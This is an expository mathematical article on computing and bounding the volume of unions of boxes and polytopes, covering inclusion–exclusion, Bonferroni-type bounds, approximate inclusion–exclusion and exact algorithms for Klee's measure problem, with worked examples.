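# Measuring the volume of unions of boxes and polytopes

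## The problem and the terms it needs

The volume of a union of shapes is the amount of space that at least one of the shapes covers. When no two shapes overlap, it equals the sum of their volumes. When they do overlap, the sum counts the shared space more than once, and the task is to correct for this with a reasonable amount of work. The best-known version, Klee's measure problem, concerns n boxes with sides parallel to the axes. It is named after Victor Klee, who in 1977 gave a fast method for the one-dimensional case, where the boxes are intervals on a line.

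The problem also arises in areas of computer science that don't look geometric. *Dynamic and Streaming Algorithms for Union Volume Estimation* (Bhore, Bringmann and colleagues, 2026) lists network reliability, counting solutions to logical formulas and evaluating queries on probabilistic databases. The inputs on which a common type of neural network violates a stated requirement form a union of polytopes, a class of flat-sided shapes that includes boxes.

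### Boxes, polytopes and pieces

A box in d dimensions is a product of d intervals, [a_1, b_1] × … × [a_d, b_d]. Its volume is the product of its side lengths, (b_1 − a_1) × … × (b_d − a_d). A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, each of the form c_1x_1 + … + c_dx_d ≤ b. Every box is a polytope with 2d inequalities, two for each coordinate. The triangle defined by x_1 ≥ 0, x_2 ≥ 0 and x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 is a polytope but not a box. In general, no product formula gives the volume of a polytope from its inequalities.

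Polytopes are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a polytope stays inside it. This is because a linear inequality that holds at both ends of a segment holds everywhere in between. Unions of polytopes are usually not convex.

"Volume" here means length in one dimension, area in two, and the corresponding measure in d dimensions. The volume of a union of disjoint sets is the sum of their volumes, and a flat set, such as one face of a box, has volume zero. Including or excluding a polytope's boundary therefore doesn't change any volume below.

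We want to measure the volume of the union of n boxes or polytopes, which we call the pieces. V_i is the volume of the i-th piece, and U is the volume of the union. The multiplicity k(x) of a point x is the number of pieces that contain it, so k(x) is 0 outside the union and between 1 and n inside it.

### Two identities and a bracket

Write 1_i(x) for the function that equals 1 when x lies in the i-th piece and 0 elsewhere. Its integral over all of space is V_i, and the n functions add up to k(x). A finite sum and an integral may change places, so

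V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n = ∫ k(x) dx.

The union consists of exactly those points where k(x) is at least 1. Hence

U = ∫ 1[k(x) ≥ 1] dx,

where the bracketed expression equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The first integral weights each point by the number of pieces that contain it, and the second gives every covered point the weight 1. Bringmann and Friedrich (2018), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, use the same identities in a grouped form. If r_k is the volume of the set of points with multiplicity exactly k, then the V_i add up to r_1 + 2r_2 + … + n·r_n, while U is r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n.

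The rectangles A = [0,4]×[0,2], B = [2,6]×[1,3] and C = [3,5]×[0,4] each have area 8. A and B share [2,4]×[1,2], of area 2; A and C share [3,4]×[0,2], of area 2; and B and C share [3,5]×[1,3], of area 4. All three share the unit square [3,4]×[1,2]. That square lies inside each pairwise overlap, so the points in exactly two rectangles have total area (2 − 1) + (2 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 5. The first identity gives 24 = r_1 + 2·5 + 3·1, so the area in exactly one rectangle is r_1 = 11, and the union has area 11 + 5 + 1 = 17.

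| Multiplicity | Area | Contribution to the sum of areas | Contribution to the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 24 | 17 |

Some information about U comes free with the separate volumes. The union contains every piece, so U is at least the largest V_i. And since k(x) is at least 1 at every covered point, the second integral cannot exceed the first. Together,

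max V_i ≤ U ≤ V_1 + … + V_n.

The right-hand side is at most n times the left-hand side, because each of its n terms is at most max V_i. For the three rectangles, the bounds are 8 and 24, which differ by the maximum factor of 3.

The separate volumes alone are not enough to narrow this bracket. Three identical rectangles of area 8 have a union of area 8 when they coincide and 24 when they are disjoint, and sliding them gives every value in between. These cases differ in the average multiplicity over the union, which is the sum of the volumes divided by U. In the example it is 24/17, or about 1.41. The average multiplicity is at most n, and sampling methods rely heavily on this bound.

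### What counts as a good estimate

An estimate is a relative approximation if it lies within a factor 1 ± ε of the true volume. For the three rectangles and ε = 0.1, any number from 15.3 to 18.7 qualifies.

An additive approximation allows an error of up to ε times the volume of a fixed domain that contains the union. If the rectangles lie in the square [0,10]×[0,10], which has area 100, then with the same ε any number from 7 to 27 qualifies. This range is wider than the trivial bracket of 8 to 24.

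A relative approximation is also an additive one, since the union is no larger than its domain. The converse fails badly in high dimension. For example, a box of side 1/2 inside the 50-dimensional unit cube has volume 2^−50. Estimating this volume as zero gives an additive error of less than 10^−15, but zero is not a relative approximation for any ε below 1.

A fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) is a randomized algorithm that returns a relative approximation with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Bringmann and Friedrich set the probability at 3/4, but this figure is a convention, because running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the median can make the chance of failure as small as desired. A running time proportional to nd/ε² meets the definition, and halving ε then quadruples the running time. Running times proportional to n·2^d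 or 2^(1/ε) don't meet it because they are exponential in d or 1/ε.

### Formulas and counting

Several results about volume rest on results about Boolean formulas, whose variables take the values true (1) and false (0). A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, such as

(x_1 AND x_2) OR (x_2 AND x_3).

A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of ORs, such as

(NOT x_1 OR NOT x_2) AND (NOT x_2 OR NOT x_3).

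The second formula is the negation of the first, so each of the eight assignments to the three variables satisfies exactly one of them.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether some assignment satisfies a given CNF formula. For the formula above, the assignment with all three variables false is a proof. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find the number of such proofs, which is 5 for this formula. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem would imply that P = NP, which few researchers believe.

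For DNF formulas the yes-or-no question is trivial, because a single AND without a contradiction is enough. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) cites counting the satisfying assignments as #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and belongs to #P. Counting is harder because the same assignment can satisfy several ANDs. In the small example, each of the two ANDs holds for two assignments, but both hold when all the variables are true, so the count is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

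This is the same correction for overlap as before, and we can draw it by replacing each assignment with a unit cube whose lowest corner is at (x_1, x_2, x_3). The first AND becomes the box [1,2]×[1,2]×[0,2], the second becomes [0,2]×[1,2]×[1,2], and their union has volume 3. Bhore and colleagues note that replacing grid points with unit cells in this way turns any problem of counting points in a union into a volume problem. Bringmann and Friedrich use translations of this kind to prove that Klee's measure problem is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input.

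### From a ReLU network to a union of polytopes

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes u, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max{0, u}. The unit is on when u is positive and off otherwise. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe ReLU as the most common activation function in neural networks today. In the networks considered here, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The activation pattern of an input is the record of which units are on for that input, and the activation region of a pattern is the set of inputs that share it.

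A tiny network shows how the polytopes arise. It has two inputs, which range over the square [0,3]×[0,3], and two ReLU units with outputs max{0, x_1 − 1} and max{0, x_2 − 1}. The network outputs their sum, and the property we want is that this sum never exceeds 1.

- With both units on, the output is x_1 + x_2 − 2, so the violating inputs satisfy x_1 ≥ 1, x_2 ≥ 1 and x_1 + x_2 ≥ 3. Inside the square they form a pentagon of area 3.5.
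- With only the first unit on, the output is x_1 − 1, and the violating inputs form the square [2,3]×[0,1], of area 1.
- With only the second unit on, they form the square [0,1]×[2,3], also of area 1.
- With both units off the output is 0, and no input violates the property.

The violating set therefore has area 5.5. It is not convex, because the points (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) both violate the property but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25), where the output is 0.5, does not.

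For deeper networks, the argument goes layer by layer. In the first layer, u is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant), so the condition that a unit is on is a linear inequality. Once we fix which units in that layer are on, each unit outputs either its u or zero, both affine in the input. The values of u in the second layer are therefore also affine in the input, and the same step repeats up to the last layer. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the resulting polyhedron explicitly, with one inequality per unit. On this polyhedron the network's output is affine, so a violation of the form "the output exceeds 1" adds one inequality, and the domain adds its own.

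The domain has to be bounded. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) points out that without a bounded domain, the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs form a union of unbounded polyhedra, whose volume may be infinite. In the tiny network, the square [2,3]×[0,1] would extend without limit to the right and downwards.

A requirement with several parts can fail in several ways. For example, "class 1 has the highest score" fails wherever class 2 or class 3 scores higher, and these two sets of inputs can overlap inside a single activation region. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) assume a network with a single output and remark that an extra layer can convert other networks to this form by reducing the requirement to one number that is positive exactly when the property holds. ReLU units can compute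 this number, since the larger of two scores a and b equals a + max{0, b − a}. The states of the added units then become part of the activation pattern, and each pattern again contributes at most one polytope.

Every input has exactly one activation pattern, so the activation regions are disjoint and together fill the input space (*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, 2025). The polytopes of the violating set can therefore touch only along their boundaries. The volume of the violating set divided by the volume of the domain is the share of inputs that fail. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues call this share the violation rate (*The #DNN-Verification Problem*, 2023). For the tiny network it is 5.5/9, or about 61%.

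### Listed and implicit unions

A union is listed if the input to the problem gives every piece explicitly. In Klee's measure problem, for example, the input gives the corner coordinates of each d-dimensional box, which are 2d numbers per box. An algorithm can then query any piece for its volume, for a uniform random point in it, or for whether it contains a given point. Bringmann and colleagues observe that each of these queries takes time proportional to d for a box.

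A union is implicit if its pieces must still be found from the description given as input. A ReLU network is such a description, and it relates to the list of pieces much as a CNF formula relates to a DNF formula. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes the rule for one unit as an OR of two cases: either u ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or u ≥ 0 and the output is u. A network with N units is then an AND of N such ORs. Multiplying it out gives an OR of 2^N ANDs, one for each pattern of units being on or off, and only this form lists the polytopes separately. Thirty units already give more than a billion candidates. Many of them may be empty (in a three-unit example from Huchette and colleagues, no input turns all three units off), but finding out which ones takes computation.

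Methods for networks therefore have to search and measure at the same time. *PREMAP* (2024), for instance, checks whether at least a share p of an input box leads to outputs of a required kind. It collects polytopes on which the requirement holds, refines them step by step, and confirms the property once their volume reaches p times that of the box.

The pieces of a listed union are given, but the multiplicity is unknown. In the violating set of a network, the multiplicity is 1 almost everywhere, so U equals the sum of the V_i, the upper end of the bracket. Computing that sum requires finding the polytopes and measuring their volumes.

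## Inclusion–exclusion and the bounds from cutting it short

Inclusion–exclusion turns the sum of the separate volumes into the exact volume of the union by also using the volumes of the overlaps. For each j from 1 to n, let S_j be the sum of the volumes of all intersections of j different pieces. S_1 is then the sum of the V_i, S_2 is the sum of the pairwise overlaps, and S_n is the volume that all n pieces share. The formula is

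U = S_1 − S_2 + S_3 − … ± S_n,

with a plus sign for odd j and a minus sign for even j.

For the three rectangles of the previous section, S_1 = 24. The pairwise overlaps have areas 2, 2 and 4, so S_2 = 8. All three rectangles share a unit square, so S_3 = 1. The union has area 24 − 8 + 1 = 17.

The proof looks at one point at a time. Write C(k, j) for the number of ways to choose j things from k, which is 0 when j is larger than k. A point with multiplicity k lies in C(k, j) of the j-fold intersections, so

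S_j = ∫ C(k(x), j) dx.

The right-hand side of the formula therefore gives the point the weight C(k,1) − C(k,2) + … ± C(k,k). By the binomial theorem, 1 − C(k,1) + C(k,2) − … equals (1 − 1)^k, which is 0 for k ≥ 1, so the weight is 1. Points outside the union get the weight 0, so integrating the weight gives U. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) uses the same identity to derive the formula for the probability that at least one of n events occurs. The two settings are interchangeable here because the volume of a set divided by the volume of a surrounding domain is the probability that a random point of the domain lands in the set.

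### The number of terms and their accuracy

Inclusion–exclusion has one term for each nonempty group of pieces, so n pieces give 2^n − 1 terms. Ten pieces give 1,023 terms and 40 pieces give about 10^12.

In general, we can't leave any term out of the inclusion–exclusion formula. Take three sets made of unit cells. In one arrangement, each set has one cell to itself and all three share one more. In another, each pair of sets shares one cell and there are no other cells. In both arrangements every set has volume 2 and every pair shares volume 1, but the unions have volumes 4 and 3 because the triple intersections differ. The last term matters less as the number of sets grows. *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion* (Linial and Nisan 1993, first published in 1990) solves the case where the volume of every intersection of n sets except the n-fold one is known. Its result implies that the volume of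 the union can then vary by a factor of at most 2^(n−1)/(2^(n−1) − 1), which is 4/3 for three sets and about 1.002 for ten.

For boxes, each term is easy to compute. An intersection of boxes is also a box, and on each axis it runs from the largest lower end to the smallest upper end. If the lower end exceeds the upper end on any axis, the intersection is empty. An intersection of polytopes is just as easy to write down, by merging the lists of inequalities, but its volume has no product formula. Each of the 2^n − 1 terms then needs its own slow volume computation, and in high dimension the practical methods return only approximations.

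Inclusion–exclusion can still be practical for small n, despite its exponential number of terms, if each term is easy to compute. Linial and Nisan give the example of the permanent, a sum of products over all n! ways to pick one entry from each row and column of an n × n matrix. Ryser's formula, a form of inclusion–exclusion, takes roughly 2^n operations instead. For n = 20, that is about a million operations, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 products.

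Approximate terms cause a separate difficulty, because their errors add up while the terms themselves cancel. Suppose that we know each intersection to within a relative error δ. In the worst case the error in the total is δ(S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n), and since a point with multiplicity k lies in 2^k − 1 intersections,

S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n = ∫ (2^k(x) − 1) dx.

For the three rectangles this sum is 24 + 8 + 1 = 33, so errors of 1% in the terms can produce an error of 0.33, or about 2% of the union. For 40 identical pieces of volume 1, the sum is about 10^12, while the union has volume 1. To get the union to within 1%, we would need every term accurate to 14 decimal places. Independent random errors would partly cancel, but their typical total would be about a million times δ.

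### Stopping early

Stopping after the first m levels reduces the computation to S_1 − S_2 + … ± S_m. This sum is at least U when m is odd and at most U when m is even, by the Bonferroni inequalities.

To prove them, we again look at a point with multiplicity k ≥ 1, which now gets the weight C(k,1) − C(k,2) + … ± C(k,m). Pascal's rule splits each C(k, j) into C(k−1, j) + C(k−1, j−1). Neighbouring terms then cancel, and what remains is

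1 − (−1)^m C(k−1, m).

The correct weight is 1. The error C(k−1, m) is never negative and enters with the same sign at every covered point, so the partial sum is too high for odd m and too low for even m. Adler and colleagues derive the same remainder as a special case of a formula for the probability that at least r events occur.

For the rectangles, the partial sums are 24, 16 and 17. In the first sum, the region of area 5 that is covered twice is counted once too often, and the unit square that is covered three times is counted twice too often, so the sum is 7 too high. The second sum counts everything correctly except the unit square, which it counts 0 times instead of once, so it is 1 too low.

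The second level helps here, but adding more levels doesn't always improve the bound. For n identical pieces of volume 1, every covered point has multiplicity n, and the partial sum after m levels is 1 − (−1)^m C(n−1, m). The partial sums for ten pieces are as follows.

| Levels used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sum | 10 | −35 | 85 | −125 | 127 | −83 | 37 | −8 | 2 | 1 |

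The first upper bound, 10, is tighter than every later one until the ninth level. With 40 identical pieces, the partial sums reach about +69 billion and −69 billion near the middle levels. The inequalities all hold, but most are weaker than max V_i ≤ U ≤ S_1, which requires no intersection volumes.

### Better bounds from pairs

Different coefficients make much better use of the same volumes. The Hunter–Worsley upper bound subtracts only some of the pairwise overlaps. Picture the pieces as dots and choose n − 1 pairs that connect all the dots without forming a cycle (a spanning tree). Then

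U ≤ S_1 − (the sum of the overlaps of the chosen pairs).

At a point with multiplicity k ≥ 1, the chosen pairs among the k covering pieces form no cycle, so there are at most k − 1 of them, and the point's weight is at least k − (k − 1) = 1. The best tree has the largest total overlap. A greedy method finds it by taking pairs from the largest overlap to the smallest and skipping any pair that would close a cycle. For the rectangles, it takes the pair B, C with overlap 4 and then one of the two pairs with overlap 2, so the bound is 24 − 6 = 18. For ten identical pieces, the bound is 10 − 9 = 1, which is exact.

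The Dawson–Sankoff lower bound needs only the two totals S_1 and S_2. For any whole number c ≥ 1,

U ≥ 2S_1/(c + 1) − 2S_2/(c(c + 1)).

This also follows point by point. The right-hand side gives a point with multiplicity k the weight 1 − (k − c)(k − c − 1)/(c(c + 1)). The product (k − c)(k − c − 1) is never negative when k and c are whole numbers, so the weight is at most 1, and it equals 1 when k is c or c + 1. The best choice of c is one more than the whole part of 2S_2/S_1. This ratio is the average number of other pieces at a point, with points weighted by multiplicity. For the rectangles it is 16/24, so c = 1 and the bound is 24 − 8 = 16, the same as Bonferroni's. For ten identical pieces, S_1 = 10 and S_2 = 45, so c = 10 and the bound is 20/11 − 9/11 = 1, whereas Bonferroni's two-level bound was −35.

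For the rectangles, the bounds 16 and 18 can't be improved if we know only the single and pairwise areas. If t is the unknown area of the triple overlap, the union has area 16 + t. The triple overlap lies inside A ∩ B, so t is at most 2, and it can take any value from 0 to 2 if the sets have suitable shapes.

With more pieces, finding the best possible bounds becomes hard. In 1965 Hailperin wrote the problem as a linear program, an optimization with linear constraints, whose unknowns are the volumes of the 2^n regions of the Venn diagram (points that lie in exactly the same pieces form one region). Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra prove in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026) that computing either end of the best interval is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This holds even when the data are only the volumes of single pieces and pairwise intersections,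 and are known to come from real sets, as measured volumes always do. Unless P = NP, quick bounds such as the two above therefore can't always be the best possible.

Triple intersections narrow the gap further. Stopping after m levels miscounts a point that lies in k of the n sets by C(k−1, m) = (m+1)/k · C(k, m+1). Since k is at most n, the total error is at least (m+1)/n · S_(m+1). Adler and colleagues subtract this minimum error from the upper bounds and add it to the lower ones. For the three rectangles and m = 2, the correction is 3/3 · 1 = 1, which raises the lower bound from 16 to the exact value, 17.

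The paper also gives an example with six events of probability 0.19, 0.20, …, 0.24, whose pairwise and triple intersections have the probabilities of independent events. Bonferroni's two-level lower bound is 0.5975, the corrected one is 0.6965, and a version that uses the triples individually gives 0.7032. The paper reports 0.7871 for a further lower bound, which averages over random orderings of the events. That figure can't be right, because six fully independent events fit the same data and their union has probability 1 − 0.81 × 0.80 × 0.79 × 0.78 × 0.77 × 0.76, or about 0.766. Evaluating the paper's formula directly gives about 0.701.

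### How many levels a good estimate needs

Linial and Nisan asked how well one can estimate the size of a union of n sets from the sizes of all intersections of at most m of them, using the best possible coefficients. They showed that for m well below √n, two families can agree on all these intersection sizes and still have unions that differ by a factor of order n/m². For m of order √n and above, the factor is at most 1 + O(e^(−2m/√n)). They also gave an explicit bound on the factor, ((λ^m + 1)/(λ^m − 1))² with λ = (√n + 1)/(√n − 1). For n = 100, this bound takes the following values.

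| Largest intersections used (m) | Number of intersections | Largest possible ratio of two unions with the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10^7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 7.1 × 10^20 | 1.07 |

The proof turns the question into one about polynomials. Consider any estimate of the form a_1S_1 + … + a_mS_m. It gives a point with multiplicity k the weight

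q(k) = a_1C(k,1) + … + a_mC(k,m),

which is a polynomial in k of degree at most m with q(0) = 0. Every such polynomial arises from some choice of coefficients. If q(k) lies within δ of 1 for every k from 1 to n, the estimate lies within a factor 1 ± δ of U. The Bonferroni coefficients give a polynomial that equals 1 exactly for k = 1, …, m and then shoots off, which is why they fail on identical sets.

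A better choice spreads the error evenly, and Chebyshev polynomials do this. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree m stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and grows very fast outside it. Linial and Nisan stretch that interval to cover the range from 1 to n. The point 0 then lies just outside, at a distance of about 2/n in the original scale. The slope of the polynomial at the end of the interval is m², so it grows noticeably over this distance only when m²/n is no longer small, and this is where √n comes from. For n = 10 and m = 2 the construction gives the estimate

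(80S_1 − 16S_2)/161,

whose weights 8k(11 − k)/161 lie between 0.49 and 1.51 for every k from 1 to 10. The estimate is thus within about 50% of U for any ten sets whatsoever. For ten identical sets of volume 1 it gives 0.497.

When m is below √n, no choice of coefficients gives a good estimate of the union, because a polynomial of such low degree can't rise from 0 at k = 0 to nearly 1 at k = 1 and then stay there up to k = n. By linear programming duality, there are then two families with the same intersections up to level m but very different unions. Any method that uses only these intersections, linear or not, must give both families the same answer.

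Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky sharpened the bound in the upper range in 1996. As *Computing the probability of intersection* (2025) states their result, the intersections up to level m determine the probability of the union to within an additive error of e^(−Ω(m²/(n ln n))), where Ω hides a constant factor, and this is the best possible up to the logarithm. Reaching an error ε thus takes about √(n log(1/ε)) levels, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about √n · log(1/ε) under the earlier bound. The improvement is possible because the polynomial has to be close to 1 only at whole numbers. Sherstov's *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion for Arbitrary Symmetric Functions* (2007) extended the theory from "at least one event occurs" to any condition on the number of events that occur. His estimates use only the totals S_j, with coefficients computable in time polynomial in n. Computing the totals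 is still the slow step, since S_10 for 100 pieces has 1.7 × 10^13 terms. Sampling methods avoid this step because they never list the intersections.

These limits apply to arbitrary sets, but special families can be easier. For the sets of assignments that satisfy the ANDs of a DNF formula, Kaski and colleagues credit Kahn and his co-authors with showing that intersections of only logarithmically many sets determine the number of satisfying assignments. If each event is unlikely enough and depends on few enough others, the method in *Computing the probability of intersection* needs only intersections of about ln(n/ε) events to approximate the probability that none of them occurs, with relative error ε. For a uniformly random point in a large box, landing in one smaller box is independent of landing in another when the two smaller boxes restrict different coordinates.

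Linial and Nisan also studied what happens when we know the size of every intersection only to within an additive error η. If η is much larger than 2^(−√n), we may learn almost nothing about the union. In their construction, the intersections of many sets are smaller than the error, so only the intersections of few sets carry information. About √n · log n correct binary digits are enough if we use Chebyshev-type coefficients and ignore the intersections of many sets. Better coefficients therefore amplify the error less than the plain formula does, but they can't eliminate the amplification.

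### When most terms vanish

If no point lies in more than K pieces, every intersection of more than K pieces has volume zero, so the formula is exact when stopped at level K. For 1,000 pieces and K = 3, this leaves at most 167 million of the roughly 2^1000 terms, and usually far fewer, since most pairs and triples of pieces don't intersect. The error amplification is at most 2^K − 1, which is 7 for K = 3. When K = 1, as in the violating set of a network, the formula reduces to S_1.

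Terms can also cancel in groups when the multiplicity is high. For the intervals [0,3], [1,4] and [2,5], the first and third meet in [2,3], which lies inside the second, so their intersection equals the triple intersection. These two terms have opposite signs and cancel, and the union has length 9 − 2 − 2 = 5. More generally, suppose the pieces have an order in which any two of them overlap only inside all the pieces between them. The pieces that cover a given point are then consecutive. If there are k of them, adding the volumes of all the pieces counts the point k times, and subtracting the overlaps of neighbours removes it k − 1 times. The Hunter–Worsley bound whose tree is this chain is therefore exact, and it needs only 2n − 1 terms.

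Daniel Naiman and Henry Wynn generalized this idea to abstract tubes. We choose a collection of groups of pieces such that every nonempty part of a chosen group is also in the collection. Suppose that at every covered point, among the chosen groups whose pieces all contain the point, those of odd size outnumber those of even size by exactly one. Then each covered point gets the weight 1, so the alternating sum over the chosen groups equals U. Goaoc, Matoušek and colleagues note in *Simplifying inclusion-exclusion formulas* (2012) that this was Naiman and Wynn's earlier definition. The later one is stronger because it requires that if we draw the groups at each covered point as dots, edges, triangles and so on, the resulting shape can shrink continuously to a single point. With this condition, cutting the shorter sum off early also gives upper and lower bounds. Naiman and Wynn point out in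 *The algebra of Bonferroni bounds* (2005) that these are at least as tight as the Bonferroni bounds at the same level.

Whether a short tube exists depends on the geometry. In *Inclusion-Exclusion-Bonferroni Identities and Inequalities*, Naiman and Wynn prove an exact identity for the union of any number of balls in d dimensions that uses intersections of at most d + 1 balls. For disks in the plane, intersections of at most three disks are enough, however many disks overlap at a point.

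Half-spaces also have small tubes, which give a formula for the outside of a polytope. The outside is a union of half-spaces, because a point is outside exactly when it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities. For the unit square with the corner x_1 + x_2 > 1.5 cut off, any point that violates both x_1 ≤ 1 and x_2 ≤ 1 also violates x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1.5, so the term for the first two inequalities cancels the term for all three. *Abstract tubes associated with perturbed polyhedra* (2011) constructs a tube for any closed convex polyhedron, after shifting its faces slightly to remove coincidences, and applies it to probabilities under multidimensional normal distributions.

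The formula for the three rectangles can't be shortened like this, because each of the seven possible regions, from "only A" to "all three", has positive area. A point in A alone forces the coefficient of A to be 1, a point in exactly A and B then forces the coefficient of their overlap to be −1, and the unit square forces the coefficient of the triple overlap to be 1.

Goaoc and colleagues prove that any family of n sets whose Venn diagram has R nonempty regions has an inclusion–exclusion formula with R^(O(log² n)) terms and coefficients ±1. Allowing other coefficients reduces the number of terms to R, but the coefficients can then grow like 4^(n/5), and the intersections must be known with extreme precision. For n boxes in d dimensions, the faces cut each axis at no more than 2n places, so R is less than (2n)^d, which is polynomial in n when d is fixed. Because the regions are disjoint,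 an algorithm that finds and measures them all can get U by adding their volumes, without subtracting any.

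## Exact volume of a union of boxes in fixed dimension

For n boxes in a fixed dimension, we can compute the exact volume of the union in polynomial time, without summing the 2^n − 1 terms of inclusion–exclusion. In the simplest case, the boxes are intervals on a line. We sort them by their left ends and go through them in order, extending the current block if the next interval starts inside it and starting a new block otherwise. For [0,3], [2,5] and [7,9], the blocks are [0,5] and [7,9], and the total length is 7. Sorting is the slowest step, so the method takes O(n log n) steps.

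Klee described this method in 1977 and asked whether a faster one exists. As *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (2026) recounts, Fredman later proved that O(n log n) is optimal. The higher-dimensional case turned out to be harder.

### Sweeping a line across rectangles

Later in 1977, Jon Bentley reduced the problem for rectangles to the one for intervals. His method sweeps a vertical line across the plane from left to right. At each position, the rectangles intersect the line in a set of intervals, and the length these intervals cover changes only where the line reaches the left or right side of a rectangle. Between two consecutive such positions, the covered area is the covered length times the distance travelled.

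For the rectangles A = [0,4]×[0,2], B = [2,6]×[1,3] and C = [3,5]×[0,4] from the earlier sections, the sweep gives five strips.

| Range of x_1 | Rectangles on the line | Covered length | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | A, B | 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | A, B, C | 4 | 4 |
| 4 to 5 | B, C | 4 | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | B | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 17 |

Computing each covered length from scratch would take about n² steps in all. Bentley instead used a segment tree, a binary tree whose leaves are the stretches between neighbouring x_2-coordinates. Each higher node represents the combined range of the leaves below it and stores how much of that range the current rectangles cover. Any interval is a union of O(log n) such ranges, so adding or removing a rectangle changes only O(log n) nodes. The line meets 2n vertical sides, so the sweep takes O(n log n) steps.

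In d dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, and each of the 2n stops requires an update to a (d − 1)-dimensional problem. Bentley's approach then takes O(n^(d−1) log n) steps, and Jan van Leeuwen and Derek Wood removed the logarithm for d ≥ 3. In 1988 Mark Overmars and Chee Yap reduced the bound to O(n^(d/2) log n), which lowered the exponent of n from 2 to 1.5 in three dimensions.

### Measuring gaps without listing them

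A more direct approach is to extend every face of every box across the whole space, forming a grid, and add up the volumes of the cells inside the union. With at most 2n cuts on each axis, the grid has up to (2n − 1)^d cells. For 1,000 boxes in three dimensions, that can be about 8 billion cells.

Merging neighbouring cells doesn't help in the worst case, because the union can have about n^d corners and faces. In the plane, for example, 500 thin horizontal strips and 500 thin vertical strips can cross a square from side to side. If strips in the same direction are disjoint and no strip touches the sides of the square parallel to it, they leave 501 × 501 = 251,001 separate holes.

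The total area of the holes is still easy to compute. A point is in a hole exactly when its x_1-coordinate avoids all the vertical strips and its x_2-coordinate avoids all the horizontal ones. The total area is therefore (uncovered width) × (uncovered height), which requires only two one-dimensional computations. Overmars and Yap divided space into cells in which the boxes form such a pattern, and kept track of the cells during a sweep.

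In 2013 Chan, in *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy*, gave a simpler algorithm that needs no sweep and takes O(n^(d/2)) steps for d ≥ 3. It computes the uncovered volume of a box-shaped cell. If the cell contains all the boxes, subtracting the result from the cell's volume gives U. The algorithm has four steps:

1. If only a few boxes meet the cell, compute the uncovered volume directly.
2. Remove every box that spans the cell in all directions but one, and contract the cell to compensate.
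3. Cut the cell in two.
4. Repeat the procedure on each half, using only the boxes that meet it, and add the two results.

### One contraction and one cut

Inside the cell, a box that spans all directions but the i-th is a slab, which restricts only the coordinate x_i. Every point whose x_i lies in the slab's range is covered, so we can delete this range from the cell and close the gap by shifting everything beyond it. The shift preserves the volume of the uncovered region. To treat all slabs in direction i together, we first find the union of their ranges with Klee's method for intervals.

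The cell [0,6]×[0,4] contains the three rectangles and has area 24, so the uncovered area should be 24 − 17 = 7. Rectangle C spans the cell from bottom to top, so it is a slab with range 3 ≤ x_1 ≤ 5. Deleting this range shrinks the cell to [0,4]×[0,4]. A becomes [0,3]×[0,2], B becomes [2,4]×[1,3], and C disappears.

The next step is a cut at x_1 = 2.

- In the left half, [0,2]×[0,4], only A remains, and it spans the half from side to side. Contracting its range 0 ≤ x_2 ≤ 2 leaves a 2 × 2 square with no boxes, so the uncovered area is 4.
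- In the right half, [2,4]×[0,4], B spans from side to side. Contracting its range 1 ≤ x_2 ≤ 3 leaves the square [2,4]×[0,2], in which A has become [2,3]×[0,1]. The uncovered area is 4 − 1 = 3.

The total is 7, as it should be.

After the first contraction, three corners of rectangles lay strictly inside the cell, at x_1 = 2, 2 and 3, and the cut is at their median, x_1 = 2. Fewer corners in a cell mean fewer rectangles to keep, because a rectangle with no corner inside the cell either misses it or spans it in some direction, in which case contraction removes it.

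In d dimensions, the (d − 2)-dimensional faces of a box take the place of a rectangle's corners. In three dimensions, these faces are the box's edges. A box that survives contraction has at least two directions, i and j, in which it does not span the cell. It therefore has a side orthogonal to each of these axes that passes through the cell, and the two sides meet inside the cell in a (d − 2)-dimensional face. The number of surviving boxes is thus at most the number of such faces that meet the cell.

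### Why the weights work

Each (d − 2)-dimensional face is orthogonal to exactly two axes. Suppose we cut across axes 1 through d in turn, producing 2^d cells. The cuts across axes i and j should each halve the number of faces in a cell that are orthogonal to both axes, so we would like each cell to end up with a quarter of the faces.

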